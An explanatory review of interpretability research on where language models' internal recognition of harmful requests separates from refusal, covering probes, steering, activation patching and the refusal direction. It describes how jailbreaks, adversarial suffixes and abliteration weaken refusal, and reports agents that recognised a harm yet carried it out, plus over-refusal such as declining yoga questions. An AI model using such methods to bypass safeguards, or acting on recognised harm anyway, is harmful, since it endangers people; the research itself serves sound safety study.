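# Where in a Language Model's Layers Recognising a Harmful Request and Complying With It Diverge

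## How a language model comes to answer or refuse a request

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most requests. Developers train them to refuse requests for harmful help, and the training usually works. When it fails, the model has often still recognised the harm in the request. A simple classifier that receives only the model's internal state, taken partway through the computation, can frequently tell that the request is harmful, even though the model goes on to help.

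In this line of research, recognition means that a model's internal state contains information that separates harmful from harmless requests. It does not imply awareness. Researchers try to find where in the model's stack of layers that information stops governing the answer. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. It requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 1 to 72 billion parameters.

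### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It takes a sequence of tokens and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks the next token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred such predictions. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases ("I'm sorry", "I cannot"), so whether the model answers or refuses depends a good deal on the first few tokens.

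Between the input and the scores lies a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 80 in the 70-billion one. Each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out encoding little more than the token itself. Every layer then adds to that vector twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the larger one) transforms what is already at the position and takes nothing from anywhere else. Written out:

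$$x_{\ell+1}(t) = x_\ell(t) + a_\ell(t) + m_\ell(t)$$

Here $x_\ell(t)$ is the vector at position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell(t)$ and $m_\ell(t)$ are the attention and MLP updates. Researchers call the vector that is updated from layer to layer the residual stream.

A signal that an early block adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds something that cancels it, even if no later block uses it. A model can therefore carry a readable sign of harm through all its layers and still comply with the request.

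The final vector is the starting vector plus every update. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive structure as central because it lets researchers attribute parts of the result to individual components. These attributions need some care, because each update depends on the stream when the block ran, so changing one early update alters many later ones.

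After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into scores for possible next words. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which words the model would favour if it stopped there. The refusal evidence in a vector is how strongly these scores favour refusal words over compliance words.

### The chat template and where to look

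Before a chat model receives a user's instruction, software places it in a chat template. The template puts a marker before the instruction to open the user's turn, and a few tokens after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier positions, so the last token of the instruction is the earliest place where the model's internal state can reflect the whole request. The last token of the prompt comes a few template tokens later, and only the final-layer state at that position is used directly to choose the first word of the reply, such as "Sorry" or "Sure".

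In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed that chat models refuse harmful instructions much less often when the prompt lacks the few template tokens between the instruction and the response. This suggests that some of the refusal forms at those tokens. The paper then separates a harmfulness signal at the last instruction token from a refusal signal at the end of the prompt.

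The answer onset is the position immediately before the first visible token of the answer. In an ordinary chat model, this is the last prompt token, but in a model that writes out its reasoning first, it comes after the reasoning, often hundreds of tokens later. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) study models with reasoning switched on and off, and set their measuring point relative to the first visible answer token in both cases.

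Neither position gives a clean measurement. A position that suits one model may not suit another. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, measures refusal at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but a few tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B. The last instruction token also varies between prompts, and may be a full stop in one and a noun in the next. In 71 of the 75 training runs that *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines, the identity of that token accounted for how "harmful" the internal state looked.

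### Safety training and the four outcomes

Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a model to continue text, harmful or not. Developers then use safety training, which adjusts the model's parameters further using example dialogues or ratings of its replies, so that it declines harmful requests and still answers ordinary ones. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get harmful help from a model that would refuse the same request if it were stated plainly. Common kinds include role-play framings, persuasion, and adversarial suffixes, which are optimised, mostly meaningless strings added to the end of the request.

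| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Correct refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Ordinary help |

Harmful compliance, in which a model gives the harmful help that a user requested, can happen without a jailbreak. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 39 per cent of plainly worded malicious requests, while Llama-2-7b-chat complied with none.

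Weng and colleagues point out that two different faults could cause the same bad answer. The model may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it but failed to refuse. A developer cannot tell from the reply alone which fault occurred, and the two would presumably need different repairs.

Some real replies are also hard to sort into the table because they open with a disclaimer, then say "However" and supply what the user wanted. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues gave up on searching for stock refusal phrases and used GPT-4 as a judge instead.

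### Four tools

The plainest way to find out how harmful and harmless requests differ inside a model is to average. A researcher runs both sets of prompts, records the residual stream at one layer and position, takes the mean for each set and subtracts:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The difference of means between a model's states on harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction in the residual stream. Projecting a new prompt's state onto that direction gives the prompt a score. This direction reflects everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, including length, topic and phrasing. Careful experiments therefore use matched pairs of prompts, nearly identical in wording except that one is harmful and the other harmless.

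A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new prompts, the property is decodable from that state. Barez and colleagues stress that a good probe shows only that the information is present, and that later layers may never use it.

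To test use, researchers intervene. In steering they add a chosen direction $v$ to the residual stream, with a strength $\alpha$, and see how the output changes:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

If adding a direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, that direction can influence refusal. But Barez and colleagues warn that the addition may act through unintended pathways, so it is less certain that the model ordinarily relies on that direction when it refuses.

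Activation patching uses a state from a real run. The researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt and stores its internal states, then runs it on a harmless prompt and, at one chosen place, substitutes the stored state for the current one. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. With $M$ as some measure of the output, such as the score for "Sorry" minus the score for "Sure",

$$\text{effect} = M(\text{patched run}) - M(\text{unpatched run})$$

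A large effect means the substituted state was enough to shift the outcome, but a small effect is less conclusive because other components may carry the same signal.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) ran the first patching experiments on refusal, using Llama-2-7b-chat. They used 32 prompts of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", half ending in a dangerous object such as a bomb and half in a harmless one such as a pie or a teddy bear. Patching the residual stream from a harmful run into a harmless one had strong effects in two places, both expected. At the object's position in early layers, the patch replaced the harmless object with the dangerous one. At the last position in late layers, it replaced the output directly.

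Unexpectedly, patching a third place also made the model refuse. This was a template token just after the instruction, in the early to middle layers. With only this state patched, the model still treated the request as one about a pie, but refused to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". Arditi and Obeso traced most of the effect to six attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Patching only those six produced a hedged, partial refusal, and doubling their contribution produced an outright refusal.

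In the reverse experiment, Arditi and Obeso ran the model on a harmful prompt but gave the six heads the values they take on a harmless one. The model still refused, as it did when they removed the heads' output. The heads were therefore sufficient to cause refusal in this model, but other routes to refusal had to exist. Arditi and Obeso proposed that early layers represent the task, early-to-middle layers compute a harmfulness feature from that representation, and later layers combine the two into a reply.

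Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which shaped most later work. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, at each template token and layer, and kept the one direction that controlled refusal best. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models refuse harmful requests much less often, with little change in most other abilities.

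They called this the refusal direction, but they described the work as an existence proof and allowed that the direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger". Their method could not determine which, because the two sets of requests differed in both harmfulness and outcome. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. In the table above, this compares correct refusals with ordinary help and leaves the other two cells nearly empty.

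Later work also qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and finds that these directions are geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

In a smaller experiment on how refusal fails, Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction in a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, while a random suffix of equal length did not. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. The experiment tested only one adversarial suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the result seemed to conflict with an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that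 such suffixes hardly change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can hold only if harmfulness and refusal are different signals.

Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden state at the last position in every layer, using models from five families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Within the first few layers, the classifiers separated malicious from normal questions with over 95 per cent accuracy. They did about as well on base models, which have had no safety training, as on chat models. Some of that accuracy may reflect differences in style, because the malicious questions came from published benchmarks and the normal ones from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

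In the higher layers of the chat models, the logit lens showed words with a negative tone for malicious questions and a positive tone for normal ones. Base models showed no such split. Jailbreak prompts remained easy to classify in the early layers but blurred the pattern in the middle ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that safety training links an existing distinction to refusal and that jailbreaks disturb the link. To test this, they replaced a middle-layer state in malicious requests with one from a harmless request. Harmful compliance rose in all seven models, to above 70 per cent in three of them but to under 2 per cent in the two Llama-2 chat models. A disturbed link therefore explains much less about the Llama-2 models than about the others.

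Also in 2024, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, in *Who's asking?*, took answers directly from intermediate layers of Llama 2 13B chat, bypassing the layers above. They used harmful requests in disguised wording, and the unmodified model responded to 39 per cent of them. The figure rose to 56 per cent when they counted a request as answered if any of the later layers they tried gave a response. They inferred that harmful content remains inside a model that refuses, and that safeguards sit in different layers for different requests. The pooled figure somewhat overstates the effect, because a dozen or so attempts give each request more chances to be answered. The best single layer reached only about 40 per cent.

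They also found that steering the model's representation of the user, for example as selfish or altruistic, changed how often it answered harmful requests more than steering it towards or away from refusal did. In that model at least, the decision to refuse depended on how the model represented the user as well as on the request.

By the end of 2024, researchers could use classifiers to decode harmfulness from early layers and could make a model refuse by adding a single vector. They had not shown that refusal depends on the same information the classifiers decode, or at which position and layer that information would affect refusal.

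## What it means for a layer to recognise harm

Whether a model recognised a harmful request and complied anyway depends on what counts as recognising it, and researchers use the word in three senses. The model may answer yes when asked whether the request is harmful. A classifier trained on the model's internal states may be able to identify the request as harmful. Or information about the harm may change what the model's later layers produce.

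A model can identify a request as harmful even when a particular probe of its internal states does not. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked three chat models of 4 to 14 billion parameters whether requests were safe. The models answered correctly for at least 96.5 per cent of the harmful requests in two standard benchmarks, and for nearly all harmless ones. Classifiers trained on the same models' internal states, using harmful questions from other datasets, missed most of the harmful requests in those benchmarks. The models presumably contained information about harm that these classifiers did not detect, at least when the models were asked about safety.

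Harm may also be decodable in a model that does not use that information to refuse. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested "abliterated" models, which are chat models whose weights have been edited to remove the refusal direction. Probes separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well in the edited and unedited models, with AUCs that differed by no more than 0.003. The edited models might still use the information for some other purpose. For example, later layers could use a harm signal when a user asks about harm, but not when a user asks for help.

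### Training a probe at every layer

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses the usual probing method. The researchers ran two sets of labelled posts, one of 400 and one of 600, through four models and stored the residual stream at the last token after every layer. They then fitted a separate logistic regression for each layer, keeping the language model's parameters fixed, and scored each probe with five-fold cross-validation.

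The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher probe score $s$ than a random harmless one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

Suppose a probe scores three harmful prompts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

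The AUC depends only on the ranking of prompts, so it doesn't require a cut-off score above which a prompt counts as harmful. This makes layers easy to compare, but it can also make a detector look better than it is. Llorente-Saguer gives the example of ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, which reached an AUC of 0.94 but caught 30 per cent of harmful prompts when the cut-off was set to flag only 1 per cent of harmless ones.

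Plotting the AUC against layer number shows how separation changes with depth. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues found almost no separation before the first layer of Qwen3-4B, a sharp rise at layer 1 and near-perfect scores in the deeper of its 36 layers. The early jump makes sense because, before the first attention block, the vector at the last position holds little information beyond the last token.

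The shape of the curve varies with what the labels mean and which texts are labelled. In the self-harm study, the AUC peaked at 93 to 97 per cent of the models' depth. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), which probes a group of fine-tuned models, reports a curve for harmful behaviour that peaks around layers 32 to 48 and then declines slightly. In the same models, a probe for how the model assesses itself stays above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards.

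The AUC at a layer depends on the method used to read the layer as well as on the information it holds, so a peak doesn't show that the model decides there, and a dip doesn't show that it loses the information. In three Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer found that the AUC of an ordinary direction fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. A method that measured the angle of each state, instead of its projection, stayed above 0.95 through all those layers. The information was therefore still present during the dip, but the ordinary direction was a poor way to read it.

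### Probes on models that comply

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Liu and colleagues argue directly that harm remains decodable when a model complies. They studied seven open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their harmful training examples were 1,000 prompts from a collection derived from explicit images on the web. Their harmless examples were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home, which an OpenAI model wrote with a structure similar to the harmful prompts. The probes were small two-layer networks, slightly more flexible than a linear probe. They read the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated any text, and reached up to 99 per cent accuracy.

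The researchers then disguised harmful prompts, for instance with role-play or a fictional frame. The disguises reduced refusals by 41 per cent, but the performance of probes in the middle layers fell by only 6 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes flagged 91.1 per cent of the prompts in a separate jailbreak benchmark.

The probes also detected harm that the models' answers missed. On a benchmark of 4,700 prompts involving nudity, violence, hate or self-harm, Qwen2.5-7B classified 28 per cent correctly when prompted to judge them. A detector that combined states from several of the model's layers classified 88 per cent correctly.

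The explicit prompts and scenes at home in the training data differ in topic, so a probe could score very well by detecting sexual content. On a mixed benchmark of tweets, harmful instructions and synthetic text, the combined detector's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.78 across the six models tested. The 91.1 per cent is a hit rate on jailbreak prompts, and a probe that flagged anything phrased like a jailbreak would have done just as well.

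Liu and colleagues also tracked detection across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, when the disguise came before the request, probes in early layers still flagged the prompt, but probes in deep layers often did not. A disguise placed after the request mainly affected the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, some disguises also made the internal state diverge sharply from that of the plain request after layer 25 of 28. Liu and colleagues interpret this as late layers overriding an earlier safety signal.

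That may be right, but the measurements don't establish it. The probes were trained on undisguised prompts, so a deep-layer probe could fail on a disguised one simply because the state was unlike those in its training data. We should also expect the late divergence whatever its cause, because the last layers prepare the first word of the reply, and a run about to begin with "Sure" will differ there from one about to begin with "Sorry". Liu and colleagues write that a high AUC shows separability, and they do not claim that the model uses these features when it generates an answer.

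### From a good probe to a model that recognises harm

The inference from "a probe separates harmful from harmless requests" to "the model recognises harm" needs several premises. Written out, they are:

1. The probe would not have scored as well with arbitrary labels.
2. The probe reads harm, and not some wording or topic that accompanies harm in its training data.
3. The probe still works on kinds of prompt that it has not seen.
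4. The model's later layers use the information that the probe reads.

**Arbitrary labels.** A linear probe on a state of $d$ numbers has $d$ weights to adjust. If there are fewer training prompts than weights, it can nearly always find a $w$ that satisfies

$$w^\top x_i = y_i$$

for every training prompt $i$ at once, whatever the labels $y_i$ happen to be. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, demonstrated this with 48 prompts and the 4,096-number states of Qwen3-8B. Half the prompts concerned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen, and half were matched controls. The probe classified its training prompts perfectly at every layer tested. A probe for food against technology did the same, and so, from layer 3 onwards, did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels.

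The difference between real and shuffled labels shows up when a probe is tested on prompts it has not seen. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) reports that shuffled labels gave about 50 per cent accuracy on held-out prompts, while true labels gave 73 to 100 per cent across eight models. A stricter test holds out a whole category, for example by training on every sensitive subject except Tibet and then testing on Tibet. In this test, Frank's political probes kept 91 to 100 per cent accuracy, while probes with shuffled labels fell to chance. Some categories were very small (Hong Kong and COVID supplied two prompts each, including controls), and the subject was political sensitivity, not harm, but the shuffled-label control can be used with any probe.

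Even good probe scores on unseen examples need a baseline. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a study of conflicts between what a model has memorised and what its prompt says, found AUCs as high as 0.94 across 21 layers, but the probe beat the range of scores from randomly chosen directions at only two of them.

Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections, so any difference between the collections, such as wording or topic, can reveal the label. Every prompt in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, ends in a full stop, while hardly any do in Alpaca, a common source of harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer found that the final punctuation mark alone separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99, and removed it before training any probes.

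Wang and colleagues looked for subtler cues of this kind. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on the same data as the probes. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these cleaned requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned requests, the probes flagged 0 to 17 per cent of them. Probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

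The paper concludes that probes learn surface patterns and not the meaning of harmfulness. The evidence is strong for these probes but weaker for what the internal states contain, because the harmless training prompts came from collections with a different style and nothing in training penalised a probe for relying on phrasing. Wang and colleagues also plotted the states along their directions of greatest variation and found that harmful and cleaned requests appeared close together. But Llorente-Saguer measured an angle of about 82 degrees between the harm direction and the main direction of variation among harmless prompts, so such a plot could easily miss the harm direction.

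A fairer test uses harmful and harmless prompts that both contain alarming words. On XSTest, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that the best text-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, while probes on internal states reached 0.878 to 0.931. The states therefore contained information about harm beyond which words were present. The probes still responded partly to how harmful a prompt sounded. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, they flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts and also 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts written to sound harmful.

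Matched pairs remove much of this ambiguity. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds large datasets of them and balances the wording across pairs. If a word often appears on one side, later pairs put it on the other, so that no single word identifies the harmful request. The jailbreak pairs put a harmful and a harmless request inside the same wrapper, so a probe that only detects wrappers would score at chance on them. The 91.1 per cent figure above lacks this check.

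Wang and colleagues' probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on test prompts from the collections used to train them, but they detected only 0 to 43 per cent of harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not in their training data. This failure occurred in all seven models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. In the three models where the researchers compared layers, probes at the first, middle and last layers all did badly.

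Llorente-Saguer got nearly the opposite result, using directions fitted to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The directions separated harmful requests in two unseen benchmarks from harmless prompts, with average AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across the models.

The two studies differ in model size, in training data and in how they read the prompt, and one of them removed the punctuation cue. They also used different metrics. Wang and colleagues counted correct labels at a fixed cut-off, and their probes labelled nearly everything in the new datasets harmless. If harmful prompts from a new source score lower overall but still score above harmless ones, accuracy at the old cut-off falls sharply while the AUC stays high. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a similar result, in which a cut-off that caught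 90 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, which scored lower. Such a shift in scores probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because the ranking also got worse on OR-Bench.

Differences in style could have contributed to the high AUCs, because Llorente-Saguer's harmful and harmless test prompts still came from different collections. The other study's probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 when both classes came from XSTest. Llorente-Saguer also tested only single, plainly formatted English prompts without adversarial suffixes, and says the method is most likely to fail outside those conditions.

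**Use by later layers.** A probe's score does not show whether later layers use the information it decodes, because the probe is fitted from outside and the model never uses its output. In Frank's work on political questions in Chinese, probes on four models picked out the sensitive questions in held-out categories with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy. Yet one model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced propaganda in 94 per cent of its replies, while another, GLM-4-9B, gave accurate answers in 88 per cent. Much the same information could be decoded from both models, but it did not determine what either would write.

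Several directions in the same layer can separate harmful from harmless requests, so a good probe does not identify which one, if any, later layers use. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer of the same models in two ways, once from the last token and once by taking the largest value of each coordinate over all the request's tokens. Both gave directions that separated the requests almost perfectly, but the directions were about 73 degrees apart. Erasing the last-token direction barely changed how well the other reading worked. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction suited to one way of reading the state, which need not be the feature the model computes with.

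Testing whether a model uses its internal information about harm requires an intervention. Zhao and colleagues intervened on the harmfulness direction in a reply-inversion test, and Frank's circuit analysis intervenes on individual attention heads.

### Judging a request and acting on it

Asking the model whether a request is harmful does not resolve all these difficulties with probes. If it answers yes, it evidently has the information and uses it, at least to answer the question. But it processes a different prompt when it carries out the request, so its internal states differ.

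Tests of AI agents show how large the gap between recognising harm and refusing to do it can be. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a phone by reading the screen and tapping. They asked the agents whether each of 144 misuse tasks, such as fraud or harassment, was harmful, and compared the answers with how often the same agents refused at the first step when told to carry out such tasks.

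| Agent | Misuse identified when asked | Refusals at the first step | Harmless tasks identified when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 96.5% | 37.9% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1% | 2.2% | 99.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6% | 7.5% | 84.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The refusal rates come from a larger set of 1,381 tasks built from the same cases, so the columns cannot be compared task by task, but the gap between them is far too wide for this to matter much. First-step refusals understate how often some agents eventually refuse. On a real phone, GPT-5.4-medium refused at some point in 76 per cent of a sample of 50 tasks.

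Sun and colleagues then used ordinary questions and answers to identify "safety neurons" in GUI-Owl and UI-TARS. These are units in the MLP blocks that were much more active on harmful questions than on harmless ones. They kept the screenshot and system prompt the same and measured these neurons while the model judged a misuse task, carried it out, or carried out a harmless task. The neurons were much less active when the model carried out the misuse task than when it judged it, and their activity was closer to the level for harmless tasks. Strengthening them at the last prompt position raised refusals from zero to between 57 and 65 per cent and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by at most four percentage points.

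So the harm signal may itself be weaker when a model acts than when it judges. But the comparison did not include a harmless task posed for judgement, and the word "harmful" in the judging prompt could activate these neurons whatever the task. The intervention shows that stronger activity can produce refusal in these models, but it does not prove that weak activity caused the original failure.

A second study, *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some agents do form the judgement while acting. It gave computer-use agents 600 office tasks in which the instruction and every screen were harmless on their own and only the combination was dangerous. In one task, the agent has to book a spa session. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A harmless version of the task sets the tub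 to 32 °C. Because the user has no bad intent, the tasks test whether judgement governs action more than whether the agent refuses a harmful request.

The researchers showed the same models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning switched on, the models answered STOP for 90 to 97 per cent of the dangerous tasks and 9 to 15 per cent of the matching harmless tasks. As agents, they carried out 18 to 51 per cent of the harms, and they had answered STOP to 81 to 89 per cent of the harms they carried out. Without reasoning, the models judged the tasks poorly, also answering STOP for 38 to 44 per cent of the harmless ones.

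Some agents wrote the problem down before going ahead. In 81 to 87 per cent of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model stated the conflict in its reasoning and confirmed the booking anyway. The paper acknowledges that written reasoning does not necessarily reflect what drives an action, but in these runs the model's text at least included the information.

In SEAM, Zhou and colleagues also paused another DeepSeek model at the last page before confirmation and asked whether the action should go ahead. The agent answered STOP in 29 to 45 per cent of dangerous tasks when the crucial fact about the person was in the record on the booking site, but in only 2 to 14 per cent when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. A verdict given with all the pages side by side therefore overstates what the agent could take into account when it clicked. Likewise, evidence from internal states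 that a model recognised a harm and complied anyway has to come from the run in which it complied.

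## Harmfulness and refusal as two separate signals

Arditi and colleagues could not tell whether their refusal direction represented refusal or harm, because their models rarely answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Separating the two requires examples of both mistakes, which Zhao and colleagues collected in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

### Where the mistakes fall

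Zhao and colleagues worked with chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They sorted plainly worded instructions without jailbreaks into four groups: refused harmful, accepted harmful, refused harmless and accepted harmless. The two groups the model handled correctly, refused harmful and accepted harmless, served as reference clusters. At each layer, they measured which cluster was closer to each instruction the model handled incorrectly.

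One of their measures uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With $c_{RH}$ as the centre of the refused harmful cluster and $c_{AH}$ as the centre of the accepted harmless one, a state $x$ gets the score

$$s(x) = \cos(x, c_{RH}) - \cos(x, c_{AH})$$

A positive score puts the instruction nearer to the refused harmful cluster. The mistakes changed sides between the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt:

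| Mistake | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, the states cluster by harmfulness, and a few template tokens later they cluster by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, and the last instruction token was the only one where accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests both fell on the side matching their true harmfulness in all three models.

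The paper raises an alternative explanation. The states at the last prompt token might still cluster by how harmful the model judges each request to be, if by then it had misjudged exactly the requests it went on to handle wrongly. Clustering can't rule this out.

The last instruction token has a different weakness, because it varies from prompt to prompt. If the harmful instructions tended to end in different tokens from the harmless ones, that alone could produce some of the clustering. This is less of a problem for the last prompt token, which is the same template token every time.

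Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or templates. They scored them the same way, for harmfulness at the last instruction token and for refusal at the last prompt token. The refusal scores fell below zero overall, but the harmfulness scores of some prompts stayed high. In those cases, the jailbreak seems to have suppressed refusal without hiding the harm from the model, and the researchers built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses the harmfulness signal. Other jailbreak prompts lowered both scores, so suppressed refusal alone doesn't explain every jailbreak.

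### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from the last prompt token. The two were nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1, but steering the models along either one made them refuse harmless instructions. The harmfulness direction might therefore be just another way to trigger refusal words.

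To separate these possibilities, the researchers needed a prompt where recognising harm and refusing would lead the model to begin with opposite words. They turned each instruction into a description of what a user wants, such as making a cake, and appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that detects harm should then start with an affirmative word instead of its usual "Sorry".

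Each prompt was run twice, once without steering and once with one direction added, and the answers were compared. With the harmfulness direction added, a harmless request should still get "No" if the direction only pushed the model towards refusal words, but "Certainly" if it changed how the model assessed the request.

The answer did become "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left "No" in place. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

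| Request in the question | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The unchanged "No" for the cake might only mean that the refusal direction has no effect on prompts of this kind. But for the bomb, adding the same direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", which means that making a bomb is harmless. The refusal direction seems to push the model towards negative words even when a negative answer is the less cautious one.

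The harmfulness direction, by contrast, produces refusals on ordinary prompts and "Certainly" on these. A change in the model's assessment of the request would produce both responses, whereas a preference for a particular word would not. I think this is the study's best evidence that the two directions differ in function.

The reply-inversion results define "refusal rate" as the share of "No" answers. A commenter called jamies objected on the discussion forum LessWrong, where the researchers had posted a summary, that a model that answers "No" has still answered the question rather than declined to answer it. If so, steering along the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal, which perhaps undermines the claim that the direction controls refusal at all. The commenter accepted that the main contrast between the two directions survives.

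Zhao, the lead author, confirmed that the figure counted "No" answers and said that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does. Adding it makes the model produce words that express refusal, which vary with the context. Zhao called this shallower than a true refusal. Zhao expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer, and sometimes still say something like "No".

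Zhao's reply is a partial concession, because if the refusal direction mainly promotes refusal words, it may have more to do with the model's choice of wording than with any decision about whether to help. Zhao also agreed that it would be worth finding out whether models represent declining to answer as a concept at all.

A later attempt to repeat the test had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harm direction flipped 33 per cent of the judgements of Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent of those of Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result failed a stricter version of the test, which matched the size of the added vector and compared it with random directions. In that version, the harm direction flipped no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.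 This shows that the original results may not hold for every model, but it doesn't overturn them, because they came from other models.

### What the refusal signal draws on

A refusal signal that differs from the harm signal must still be based on something the model represents. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether refusal draws on everything a model represents about right and wrong or on something narrower. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer also publishes its training checkpoints.

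The experiment starts from pairs of short texts, one with moral content and one without. For example, a driver might stop to help a fallen cyclist in the first text, and slow down and wait for a traffic light in the second. The differences between the model's states on such pairs span a set of directions, the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson ordered these directions by how much of the variation each one captures.

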